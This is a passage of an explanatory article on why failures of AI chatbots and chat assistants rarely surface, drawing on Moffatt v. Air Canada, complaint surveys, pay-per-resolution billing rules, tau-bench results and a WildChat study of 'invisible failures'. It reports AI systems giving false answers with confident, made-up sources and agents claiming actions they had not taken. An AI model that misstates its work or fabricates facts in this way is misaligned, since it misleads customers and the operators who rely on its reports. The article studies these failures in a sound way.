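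CBA has since moved further in that direction. Its new platform, built with Microsoft, handles more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month, Tarre reports. It sends regulated matters such as fraud disputes down a fixed path and passes customers to a specialist when their language suggests they are vulnerable. The specialist receives the context of the conversation, so an attentive one could spot the bot's earlier mistakes, and a button for reporting them would be easy to add. But the bank says about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved" within the messaging channel, and it hasn't explained who decides that. If some of those customers got a wrong answer, the specialists will learn of it only from those who come back.

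## Air Canada's chatbot and the customers who complain

In November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that the airline would refund part of a full-price ticket after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. Moffatt saved a screenshot, argued with the airline for months, then took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sets out what the chatbot wrote and how the airline responded. Research on complaints helps explain why few chatbot errors leave such a full public record.

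### A refund that didn't exist

Air Canada offers reduced fares to people travelling because a close relative has died. On the day of the death, Moffatt asked the chatbot about these fares. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which said the airline would not consider requests made after the trip.

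Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount was. By Moffatt's account, the employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. The call was a chance to catch the mistake, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply for the discount.

Moffatt then paid $794.98 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the refund the day before the return flight. Months of emails followed, and on 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. But the representative also pointed out the link to the correct policy, and the airline didn't pay the refund.

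Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The exchange took place shortly before ChatGPT came out, and the reply had its own formatting and a link, so the reply was probably prewritten. If so, other customers who asked about bereavement fares would have read the same wrong answer. The airline could have searched its chat logs for these customers and offered them refunds, but there is no public sign that it did.

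### The airline's defence

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt hadn't used the term. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and negligently told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

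The airline's better argument was that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy. Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to trust the policy page more than the chatbot, or to check one part of a website against another. This reasoning makes it harder for an operator to excuse a wrong answer by linking to the right one. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

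Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between what the two flights cost and what he calculated they would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

The award was $20 too low. Moffatt had correctly added up the price of the two tickets as $1,640.36, but Rivers mistakenly corrected it to $1,630.36. He made another $10 error in calculating the discounted fare.

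### From a screenshot to the news

Several things had to happen before the public heard about this wrong answer:

1. Moffatt had to discover the error, which happened only because the airline turned down the refund.
2. Moffatt had to have proof. Without the screenshot, the main evidence would have been in the airline's own chat logs.
3. Moffatt had to keep writing to the airline for almost three months.
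4. Moffatt had to hold out for the money. The airline said it had provided a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt said they hadn't accepted it.
5. Moffatt had to file a claim. The tribunal made this fairly easy, because it charged $125, decided the case on written evidence and didn't require a lawyer.
6. The airline had to contest the claim instead of paying.
7. The tribunal had to publish its decision and journalists had to notice it. Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* (2024) appeared the next day, 15 months after the chat.

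If every misled customer discovered the error, and each of the six later steps had an even chance of happening, only one error in 64 would become public. The real odds are unknown, but most errors can stay private even if no single step is very unlikely.

Air Canada's staff knew about the error a year before the decision. If the airline had paid in February 2023, it could still have corrected the chatbot, and the error would not have become public. Most chatbot errors that reach a court or tribunal are therefore ones where the operator refused to pay, so these cases are a poor guide to how often chatbots go wrong.

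The award also gave the airline little financial reason to prevent such errors. Before tax, Moffatt's two fares were $616 higher than the reduced ones. If other misled customers overpaid by the same amount and would otherwise have got the discount, the airline gained $616 from each of them and lost $812 to each who won a case like Moffatt's. It would have lost money overall only if more than three-quarters of the misled customers won. This calculation leaves out staff time and bad publicity, and the publicity may well have cost Air Canada more than the award.

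### "One in 26"

According to a popular statistic, only one in 26 unhappy customers, or about 4%, complains. People usually credit it to TARP, a research firm that studied complaints for the White House in the 1970s, but rarely say which customers it covered or what counted as a complaint. TARP is a plausible source, but the original calculation is hard to find, and the figure doesn't match the results of surveys that describe their methods.

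For the White House study, described in *When Will We Ever Learn* (Grainer, Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2017), interviewers visited 2,513 American households in 1976 and asked about the most serious problem each had had with a product or service in the past year. The National Customer Rage Survey has repeated the main questions since 2003. The *2025 National Customer Rage Study* (Customer Care Measurement & Consulting, 2025) found that 77% of customers had had a problem in the past year, up from 32% in 1976. Some of the increase may come from changes in method, since the latest survey questioned 1,000 people online. Of those with a problem, 59% lost time over it, a full day on average (AZ Big Media, *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows*, 2025).

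Most people complain about their most serious problem. Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Key Findings & Implications from the 2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020), based on 1,026 people, found that 72% did. Those who complained contacted the company about three times on average, and 58% of them felt they got nothing for it.

Smaller problems draw fewer complaints. Best and Andreasen (1977), in *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, report on telephone interviews with 2,419 people in 34 American cities. The interviewers asked about 34 kinds of purchase, and asked even satisfied customers how each could have been better, which brought up many minor faults. People had complained about 42% of the problems that weren't only about price. The rate was lowest for cosmetics, at 14%, which is still more than three times the popular figure. *Complaint as a Problem-Solving Mechanism*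 calls this survey more useful than another national survey of the time, but methodologically weaker.

One in 26 is therefore far too low as a general rate, but it could be about right for complaints that go beyond the shop or front-line employee. In Best and Andreasen's survey, about one complaint in 27 went to a third party, such as a consumer agency, a lawyer or the Better Business Bureau, though nothing connects this result to the popular figure.

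Goodman and Hatanaka (2017), in *Consumer Complaint Behavior in Multiple Countries*, conclude from email surveys that most consumers with a problem don't complain. The true share who stay silent could be higher than the surveys found, because only 10% to 30% of the people emailed replied, and someone who ignores a survey may also be less likely to complain.

Best and Andreasen also found that customers did nothing about 60% of their problems, counting those about price. In another 6% of cases, they only changed brands, sellers or buying habits. Customers put up with problems more often than they left or complained, the responses Hirschman called exit and voice. An operator that carefully tracked complaints and lost customers would still have missed most of these problems.

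These surveys cover only problems that customers noticed. Best and Andreasen deliberately left out faults that buyers can hardly detect, such as unnecessary surgery. If users often miss a chatbot's wrong answers, they would report a smaller share of its failures than these surveys suggest.

### Which failures people complain about

Best and Andreasen separated obvious faults, such as a broken product or a wrong bill, from matters of judgement, such as poor design. They also separated problems that people mentioned when they called a purchase unsatisfactory from those that satisfied customers mentioned only when the interviewer asked what could have been better. The table shows what share of each kind people had complained about.

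| | Obvious fault | Matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Customer was dissatisfied | 66% | 42% |
| Customer was satisfied but named a problem when asked | 52% | 24% |

Cost also mattered. People complained about 58% of problems when both the problem and the purchase were of a kind that is usually expensive, but only 32% when both were cheap. Among people who had bought expensive products, those still paying in instalments complained about 59% of problems, compared with 48% for those who had paid cash. Someone still paying in instalments can threaten to stop, an option that a customer who has paid in full for a plane ticket doesn't have.

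Moffatt complained about an expensive mistake that was easy to prove, because the screenshot contradicted the airline's policy page. A user who wastes ten minutes on a vague answer has lost little and can't easily prove that the answer was bad, so the operator is unlikely to hear about it.

### Who complains

Complaints also come disproportionately from better-off people. Best and Andreasen sorted households into four groups by income, education and occupation:

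| | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases in which the household noticed a problem | 15.8% | 21.6% |
| Noticed problems that it complained about | 38.4% | 45.8% |
| Complaints per 1,000 purchases | 60.7 | 98.9 |

The highest group complained 63% more often per purchase than the lowest. About two-thirds of this gap arose because the lowest group reported noticing fewer problems. Best and Andreasen thought it very unlikely that poorer households were buying better goods. They suggested that these households expected poor quality and so didn't see it as a problem, or felt powerless to protest. In three of the four groups, white households complained about a larger share of their problems than black households did, though the samples of black households were small.

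Making it easier to complain would therefore probably close only part of the gap, because people who expect a bad chatbot may not think to report a useless answer.

The survey is 50 years old, and people can now complain from a phone in a few minutes. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, although it is thinner. Banking Exchange's *Surprises in CFPB's complaint database* describes the consulting firm Deloitte's analysis of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). More complaints came from richer and older neighbourhoods. People there also have more financial products to complain about, but the pattern held when Deloitte looked only at mortgage complaints in areas where many people had mortgages. The analysis compares neighbourhoods, so it can't show that the richer people in each one were those who complained.

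Better-off people may also get better results from complaining. In the 2025 rage survey, complainants who called themselves upper class were nearly twice as likely as everyone else to be satisfied with the outcome. The 1,000 respondents can't have included many upper-class complainants, so this result is shaky, and Best and Andreasen had found no significant difference by status. But if it is right, people of lower classes have a good reason not to complain.

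There is less evidence about language. The CFPB warned in its 2023 report on bank chatbots that they fail more often for people with limited English, because developers train them on a narrow range of dialects. These customers may also find it harder to write a complaint in English. The bureau takes complaints by phone in more than 180 languages, which should help, but its report doesn't give the number of chatbot complaints from people with limited English. If these customers meet more failures and report fewer of them, a bank that judges its chatbot by complaints could conclude that it serves them well.

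### What bank customers told the regulator

The CFPB built much of its 2023 report on complaints, which show clearly how customers get stuck in what the bureau called "doom loops". One customer had a credit card payment due that day, but the virtual assistant kept "sending me in circles" and the customer expected a late fee. Another person got a debt collection notice for a debt they said they didn't owe. The phone menu asked for account details and the online chat told them to log in, but they had no account. The systems' designers had apparently assumed that everyone who got in touch would be a customer.

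A bank's own statistics could easily miss both cases. Neither person had reached staff, so both contacts would count as contained. The second person also wasn't a customer of the debt collector, so a customer survey would not have included them.

A complaint doesn't always show whether a machine was at fault. One customer complained that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute over a transaction but never did. The following week, a "chat agent" admitted that no dispute had been opened and made the same promise, again without result. The bureau presents the case as an example of chatbots' limits, but the agents could have been people, and the customer may not have known whether they were.

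We can't tell from the complaints how often chatbots fail. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, had handled over a billion interactions by October 2022. A 0.1% failure rate would mean over a million failures, and a 5% rate would mean over 50 million. The bureau quotes fewer than a dozen complaints about all companies' chatbots and automated systems, which is compatible with either rate. It also cites a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated, but that survey wasn't limited to banks, and a frustrated customer may still have got an answer.

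The bureau would have needed a random sample of conversations from the banks to estimate a failure rate, and its report doesn't use one. At the end of the report, the bureau promises to monitor the market and encourages people who can't reach a human to send in more complaints.

The bureau doesn't appear to have published a follow-up on chatbots, and its complaint database has become harder to use for one. FrankonFraud's *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026), an analysis on a fraud blog, counted 17.1 million complaints. Only 22% had a published description of what happened, which is where a customer would mention a chatbot. Of those descriptions, 43% were exact copies of at least one other. A copied complaint may still be true, since people with a real grievance may use a template they found online. But CFPB (2026) reported that credit repair firms and others were misusing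 the complaint process.

Companies may also be taking the complaints less seriously. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, companies answered 99.7% of complaints on time in 2024 but now refuse customers' requests more often because they have realised that the bureau "has lost its bite". If people come to expect a refusal, fewer will describe what went wrong.

The large number of copied complaints also makes trends misleading. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 complaints mention a chatbot one year. The next year 1,500 do, but template letters have raised the total to 300,000. The share that mention chatbots has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, although the number has risen by half.

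## AI support agents paid for each resolved case

Many operators now rent an AI support agent from a software vendor and pay only for the conversations the vendor counts as resolved. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports a survey of 830 software decision-makers in the first half of 2026, in which 18.7% of enterprises used some form of outcome-based pricing.

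Users who give up improve an operator's containment rate. When the operator pays per resolution, it may also be charged for those users, which gives it a reason to find out what happened to them. But the vendor that collects the fee also defines what counts as a resolution.

### When silence counts as success

Some users write back to say that an answer helped, but many just stop writing, and the vendor has to decide how to count their cases. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives Intercom's rules for its agent, Fin. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives Salesforce's rules, as explained by its head of product for service agents. Gorgias, Zendesk and HubSpot describe theirs on their help pages, HubSpot's being *Understand the customer agent*.

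| Vendor | Price per resolution | If the user goes silent after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | $0.99 | Counts as resolved |
| Salesforce | $2 | Counts after two hours in a chat or 10 minutes on a call |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | Counts after 72 hours |
| Gorgias | Depends on the plan | Counts after 72 hours |
| Zendesk | Comes out of an allowance | An AI model decides after 72 hours |

Intercom is open about the consequences. Sher writes that if a user is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves, this counts as an "assumed resolution" and the operator pays. The operator doesn't pay if Fin detects the frustration and hands the user to staff, or if Fin's last message was a question. Operators can also set Fin to collect details before it passes a user on, and Intercom still charges for a resolution if a user asks for a person but gives up during these questions. This rule is harder to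 defend, since Sher promises elsewhere on the same page that operators never pay when a user asks for a person.

Salesforce announced that there would be no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but in practice the customer has to express that unhappiness before leaving. The head of product told Martin that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next" when someone closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Salesforce reported that its agent had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on the company's own help site, but didn't say how many of those users had confirmed that their inquiry was resolved.

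HubSpot's definition of a resolved conversation seems to have become looser. In April 2026, when HubSpot began charging $0.50 per resolved conversation, a conversation didn't count as resolved if it was handed to staff within 72 hours, according to HubSpot's *Analyze your customer agent's performance*. By August, a handoff ruled out a resolution only if the user had triggered it. If an employee sees the AI failing and takes over unasked, the conversation can now count as resolved. HubSpot also finalizes the result after 72 hours, so a later complaint doesn't change it. If a user replies to an email after four days that the answer was useless, and then ignores a second answer, HubSpot's rules appear to allow two charges for one unsolved problem.

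Zendesk has the strictest rule of the five. Since May 2026, it has used a language model to check, after the 72 hours, whether each request was satisfactorily resolved. Conversations that pass this check are "verified resolutions" and use up some of the operator's allowance, while the rest are "contained resolutions" and cost nothing. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar check for an agent that is free for now.

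An AI model that reads only the chat may still approve a plausible but wrong answer, such as the one Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt.

### What the rule does to the bill

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent handles 1,000 conversations at $1 per resolution. The user confirms the problem is solved in 300 of them, stops replying in 450, and is transferred to staff in 250. All 300 confirmations are correct. Of the 450 users who stopped replying, 250 got what they needed and 200 gave up or believed a wrong answer, so the AI solved 550 problems in total. If a second AI model checked the 450 conversations without a confirmation or transfer, it would approve 90% of the successes and 40% of the failures.

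| How silence counts | Resolutions | Bill | Reported resolution rate | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 300 | $300 | 30% | $0.55 |
| If the AI model approves | 605 | $605 | 60.5% | $1.10 |
| Always | 750 | $750 | 75% | $1.36 |

When silence always counts as a resolution, the resolution rate equals the containment rate. The operator pays the vendor $200 for failures, but the manager who chose the vendor can report a rate of 75% instead of 55%. When silence never counts, the operator gets 250 solved problems without paying for them.

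A vendor that could bill only for confirmations would presumably charge more for each, and at $2.50 it would earn the same $750. The billing rule therefore has less effect on the size of the bill than on what the vendor gains or loses by changing the product. Suppose the vendor makes it easier to reach a person, and 100 of the 200 silent users whose problems weren't solved now reach one. The vendor loses $100 if silence always counts as a resolution, $40 if an AI model checks the silent cases, and nothing if only confirmations count.

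The operator saves at most $100 in fees, but having staff handle those 100 users costs it $1,350 at Gartner's median of $13.50 per contact. So paying per resolution gives the operator a reason to dispute a false success, but a much weaker reason to help the user. A vendor that ignores failures may still lose clients, because operators can switch vendors if their customers keep complaining.

### What operators found when they checked

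Zendesk's clients began checking its resolution counts in 2024, when the company told them it would charge per resolution. James (2024) asked for feedback in a forum thread, *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, and received a lot of it. One client calculated that in about 60% of its "automated resolutions" the customer had simply left. Another, in a copy of the thread, found that Zendesk had counted 2,100 resolutions in 30 days, while customers had confirmed only 401. That client also reviewed 192 of the resolutions and thought at least 40% were so bad that an employee who had handled them that way would need a serious talk.

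These clients were facing higher bills, and clients with accurate counts had less reason to post. Customers confirmed 401 resolutions, but some who said nothing may also have been helped, so the true number was probably between 401 and 2,100. Confirmations can also be wrong. Some clients in the thread reported that customers had unknowingly closed their own requests by marking a help article as useful.

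One Zendesk client checked about 100 requests that had received an automatic email with suggested articles, and found that about 30% of those counted as resolved were not. It traced the errors to its own backlog. A customer might write on Thursday morning, find no answer in the articles, and wait for a person to reply. If staff were busy and didn't reply until Monday, more than 72 hours had passed without another message from the customer, and Zendesk counted the request as resolved.

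A Zendesk product manager replied that the company had previously received little negative feedback about this rule, and that over 90% of requests were resolved within 72 hours. Zendesk had also begun excluding conversations that ended with the bot failing to understand the user. Later in the thread, the company said it was studying whether to have an AI model check the automatic emails too. The price had prompted clients to read conversations that no customer had complained about, and their reports reached people who could change the rule.

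### Audits and refunds

Vendors can answer that operators can check the resolutions they are charged for. Zendesk (2026) introduced a list of every resolution it counts, with a ticket number where one exists, and keeps the data for up to two years. Intercom lets operators look up each conversation they paid for. It also cancels the charge if the user later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. These protections are useful, and cancelling the charge for reopened cases makes a fixed waiting time less important.

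But the operator gets the charge refunded only if the user returns to the same conversation. If the user phones, starts a new chat or gives up, the operator still pays. Salesforce offers transcripts when an operator disputes a bill, "to verify the rules were applied correctly". A transcript can prove that the user went silent for two hours, but it may not show whether the user received a promised refund.

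Checking every silent conversation would lose money. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends three minutes on each, a check costs $1.50, more than the $0.99 it could recover from Intercom. Checking a random sample of 200 would cost $300 and estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share of conversations with failures the reviewer can recognise. A large operator could recover that cost if its contract let it apply the result to the whole bill. Mansfield, whose firm helps companies negotiate with Salesforce, advises them to include in the order form the definition of a resolution, the reports for checking bills and the procedure for disputes.

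No published study seems to compare the resolutions vendors bill for with users' own accounts. Such a study would be simple to run. An operator could write to a random sample of users a week or two after their conversations and ask whether the problem was solved, making a special effort to reach those who had stopped replying.

### Checking what the agent did

Developers test AI agents by a stricter standard. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test, usually written tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an invented shop or airline. A language model plays the customer from written instructions. The agent gets a policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing database records. The researchers worked at Sierra, which builds customer service agents.

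In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy allows either the return or the exchanges, but not both. The customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if the final database shows the bottle marked for return and no other changes, and its messages include 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that tells the customer the return is done without entering it fails, even if the customer sounds satisfied.

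The comparison works because the researchers designed each task to have one correct result and recorded it beforehand. Live conversations have no such recorded result, so a vendor can't simply bill by the same method. The check can also miss mistakes. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could pass even if it broke the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

### Succeeding every time

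An operator needs an agent that gets the same request right for every user. The tau-bench researchers therefore proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%.

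If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, a measure called pass^8. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. In the original 2024 results, the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of shop tasks at a single attempt and had a pass^8 just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

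A task that always fails is easier to fix, because an engineer who receives a complaint can repeat the request and see the failure. If the task fails only one time in ten, the engineer's first attempt will probably work, and the complaint may look like the user's mistake.

CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* reports results for 2026 models on a related test. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 67% of the time on one attempt and 58% on all three attempts. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on one attempt, at 68%, but worse on all three, at 53%. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of tau-bench in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing the score for repeated attempts by the score for one. Applied to the CAR-bench results, that measure gives 87% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.2.

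### Newer tests and scores

Sierra has since broadened the test. The second version added a phone company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent has to talk them through repairs (*J-tau*, 2026). The third, announced in Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, corrected some older tasks and added tests in which agents search large collections of company documents or hold spoken conversations. Sierra's *τ-voice* applies the same database check to 278 spoken tasks.

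On the airline tasks, the best model in 2024 succeeded 35% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 80.0%, in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* run on 20 November 2026. The tasks have changed since 2024, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenRouter also runs the test to compare the companies that host models, not to find the best model.

The newer banking tasks are harder because the agent must find the relevant rules in the bank's documents. Earlier in 2026, Sierra reported a best score of roughly 37%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores are for single attempts.

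*J-tau*, published in October 2026, reports that the tau-bench test still contains tasks that are impossible or have no single right answer, and that its method of combining scores overstates how well some models perform.

### When the user and the database disagree

Simulated customers are also easier to serve than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in 165 tau-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent passed the benchmark's check in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to give all their details at once and stay polite when things went wrong. The Pittsburgh bus line had a similar gap between student volunteers and real riders.

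Zhou and colleagues then asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. This is the closest available comparison between an automatic count of resolutions and users' own accounts. Participants judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. With a 63.6% pass rate, this means they judged about 68% of all conversations successful. That total is close to the pass rate, but participants' judgments differed from the benchmark's results in nearly half of the conversations.

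Some of the disagreement reflects faulty tasks, or good solutions that the benchmark didn't allow for. An agent can also pass by correctly refusing a request, which leaves the customer with nothing. And the participants were playing a role, with no money or parcel at stake. But some of them probably approved of conversations in which the agent had done the wrong thing. Real customers might well write "that helped" after such a conversation, and the vendor would count a confirmed resolution. They would discover the mistake when the wrong lamp arrived, perhaps more than 72 hours later.

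## Chat assistants: failures that users never mention

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT takes questions on almost any subject, so its operator often has nothing to check an answer against. An airline can compare its chatbot's reply with its refund policy, but OpenAI can't look up whether a cover letter got someone an interview. It has the conversation, including anything the user typed after the answer, and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

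### What 100,000 conversations contained

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many failures leave no trace in what users type. They drew 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Potts and Sudhof left out immediate refusals, explicit material and attempts to get around ChatGPT's rules.

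AI models did the labelling in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each went through the conversations with a list of 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Then Claude Opus 4.6 received a short report of the signals the three had found, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. It found failures in 62,557 conversations:

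| Type of failure | Conversations | Share | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% | Objected, corrected the assistant or repeated the request |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% | Gave no sign that anything was wrong |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% | Reacted to one problem and missed another |

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation could belong to more than one. Each of the three most common types occurred more often than all the visible failures combined. In a "walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they needed and doesn't say so. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant gives a competent answer to a slightly different question, and neither points this out. In a "confidence trap", the assistant states something false with complete certainty, often citing sources that sound real, and the user believes it.

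Asking users afterwards could reveal many walkaways, but not a confidence trap that the user hadn't yet discovered.

### How far to trust the 79%

Satisfied users also often leave without saying anything. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports praise in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that people often end the conversation once they are satisfied. An AI model labeling a conversation that ended this way therefore has to assess, without a reply from the user, whether the last answer was good enough.

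When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled the raw conversations, they agreed on which were walkaways only 49% of the time. When they used the report of signals instead, they agreed 91% of the time, but both were then working from the same summary, so they could easily agree on a wrong label. Potts and Sudhof read some conversations to develop the categories, but they measured agreement only between AI models.

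People might not have done much better. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, human labellers barely agreed on the quality of interactions in a sample of WildChat conversations. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Users know best whether an answer disappointed them. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They tested how well GPT-5.1 could pick out the messages that followed those answers. On their scale, random guessing would score 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. GPT-5.1 scored about 20% when given only the assistant's answer and 26% when given only the user's next message. The best method tested, a small model trained for the task, scored 33%.

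This result is a good reason to doubt that an AI model can tell from an answer whether the user was content with it. The labels in the larger study may still be better than guesses, since GPT-5.1 saw at most one exchange at a time and a user can be dissatisfied with a correct answer.

Conversation length also affects whether a failure is visible. In Potts and Sudhof's sample, 63% of conversations consisted of one message and one answer. A failure in one of these is invisible by definition, because any reaction from the user would have made the conversation longer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

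Some people do get a useless answer and leave, so the 50% figure isn't a better estimate for all conversations. The study's totals imply that about 36,000 of the invisible failures were in single-message conversations. If half of those users had been satisfied, about 70% of the remaining failures would still be invisible. The study is fairly good evidence that most failures drew no reaction, but the exact share depends heavily on guesses about whether the people who left were satisfied.

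Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, which has an interest in monitoring AI products, and their paper recommends their categories for this monitoring. They have published their code and data, so others can check the labels.

Visible failures were most over-represented in software development. Programmers can run the code and see that it doesn't work, and Potts and Sudhof suggest that many are experts who readily tell the assistant when it fails. Silent mismatches were more typical of creative writing. An operator that ranked subjects by complaints could wrongly conclude that its assistant was worst at programming, because programmers are better at catching its mistakes.

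### The same questions put to newer models

The assistants in WildChat are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single-message prompts and had four newer models answer them. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

The second finding isn't very informative, because no user saw the new answers and so none could have objected to them. The first is more useful, but the newer models included the three that did the labelling. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their method may have worked partly because the labellers were much more capable than the models in WildChat. The labellers may have missed some of the newer models' failures, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

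The 41.7% figure is also hard to reconcile with the main results. The study's totals imply that about 57% of single-message conversations in the full sample were failures, so the original answers in the smaller sample should have failed at a similar rate. Newer models surely fail less often, but how much less is uncertain.

The changes in particular signals are revealing. The first column of figures is for the original answers and the second for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

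| Problem | Original | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted off topic | 3.7% | 0% |
| Conversation stalled | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Assumed something without saying so | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Answered without asking a clarifying question | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Gave more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

Problems that a user would notice at once have almost disappeared, while unstated assumptions have fallen by only about a third. This fits the worry that the failures left after an upgrade are the ones that look like successes. The support is modest because AI models assigned the labels, and some labels, such as "gave more than the user asked for", describe things many users wouldn't mind.

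### Why users say so little

Few people use the rating buttons. In nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6% (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025, *Reading Between the Lines*). *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites research finding that 1% to 3% of users give such ratings. These rates are far below the complaint rates for household purchases, though a bad answer is usually a much smaller loss than a faulty washing machine.

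Users give more feedback in their messages, but estimates vary widely. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a data set in which only about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations closely and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of the later messages in long conversations.

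Part of the difference is that Liu and colleagues counted indirect feedback, such as rephrasing a request or asking for missing details. Automated counts can also miss a lot. GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, found only 36% of the feedback in the conversations they had labelled. People who stay in a conversation therefore seem to correct the assistant fairly often, but usually without saying so.

*Feedback by Design* helps explain what users do when they don't report a failure. The researchers interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chat assistants for complex work such as coding and research. When an answer was bad, many just reworded the request, which one person attributed to "sheer laziness". Others started a new conversation, tried a rival assistant, or fixed the answer themselves because that was quicker. One said they would abandon a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20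 minutes.

Some users had tried to give better feedback but couldn't explain why an answer was wrong or describe the style they wanted. Corrections often didn't help, because the assistant apologised and repeated the mistake, or drifted further from the original goal. After a few such experiences, it is reasonable to stop explaining. The five less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

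Sixteen interviews can't show how common each response is, but they do show how little of this reaches the operator:

| What the user does after a bad answer | What the operator's log shows |
|---|---|
| Rewords the request | A second, similar message |
| Starts again | Two conversations, which may look unrelated |
| Repairs the answer themselves | Nothing after the answer |
| Tries a rival assistant | Nothing after the answer |
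| Gives up | Nothing after the answer |

The last three look the same as a satisfied user leaving. If a user copies an answer and then spends an hour correcting it, the exchange may even look like a success, because copying suggests the answer was useful.

Operators can make feedback easier to give. In a second experiment, the researchers had 20 people complete one writing task with ChatGPT and another with a modified assistant. The modified assistant let them comment on particular passages and could help them turn a vague reaction into a specific instruction. They gave more and better feedback with it. But participants had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether these tools would persuade someone who was about to leave to stay.

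### Flattery that users liked

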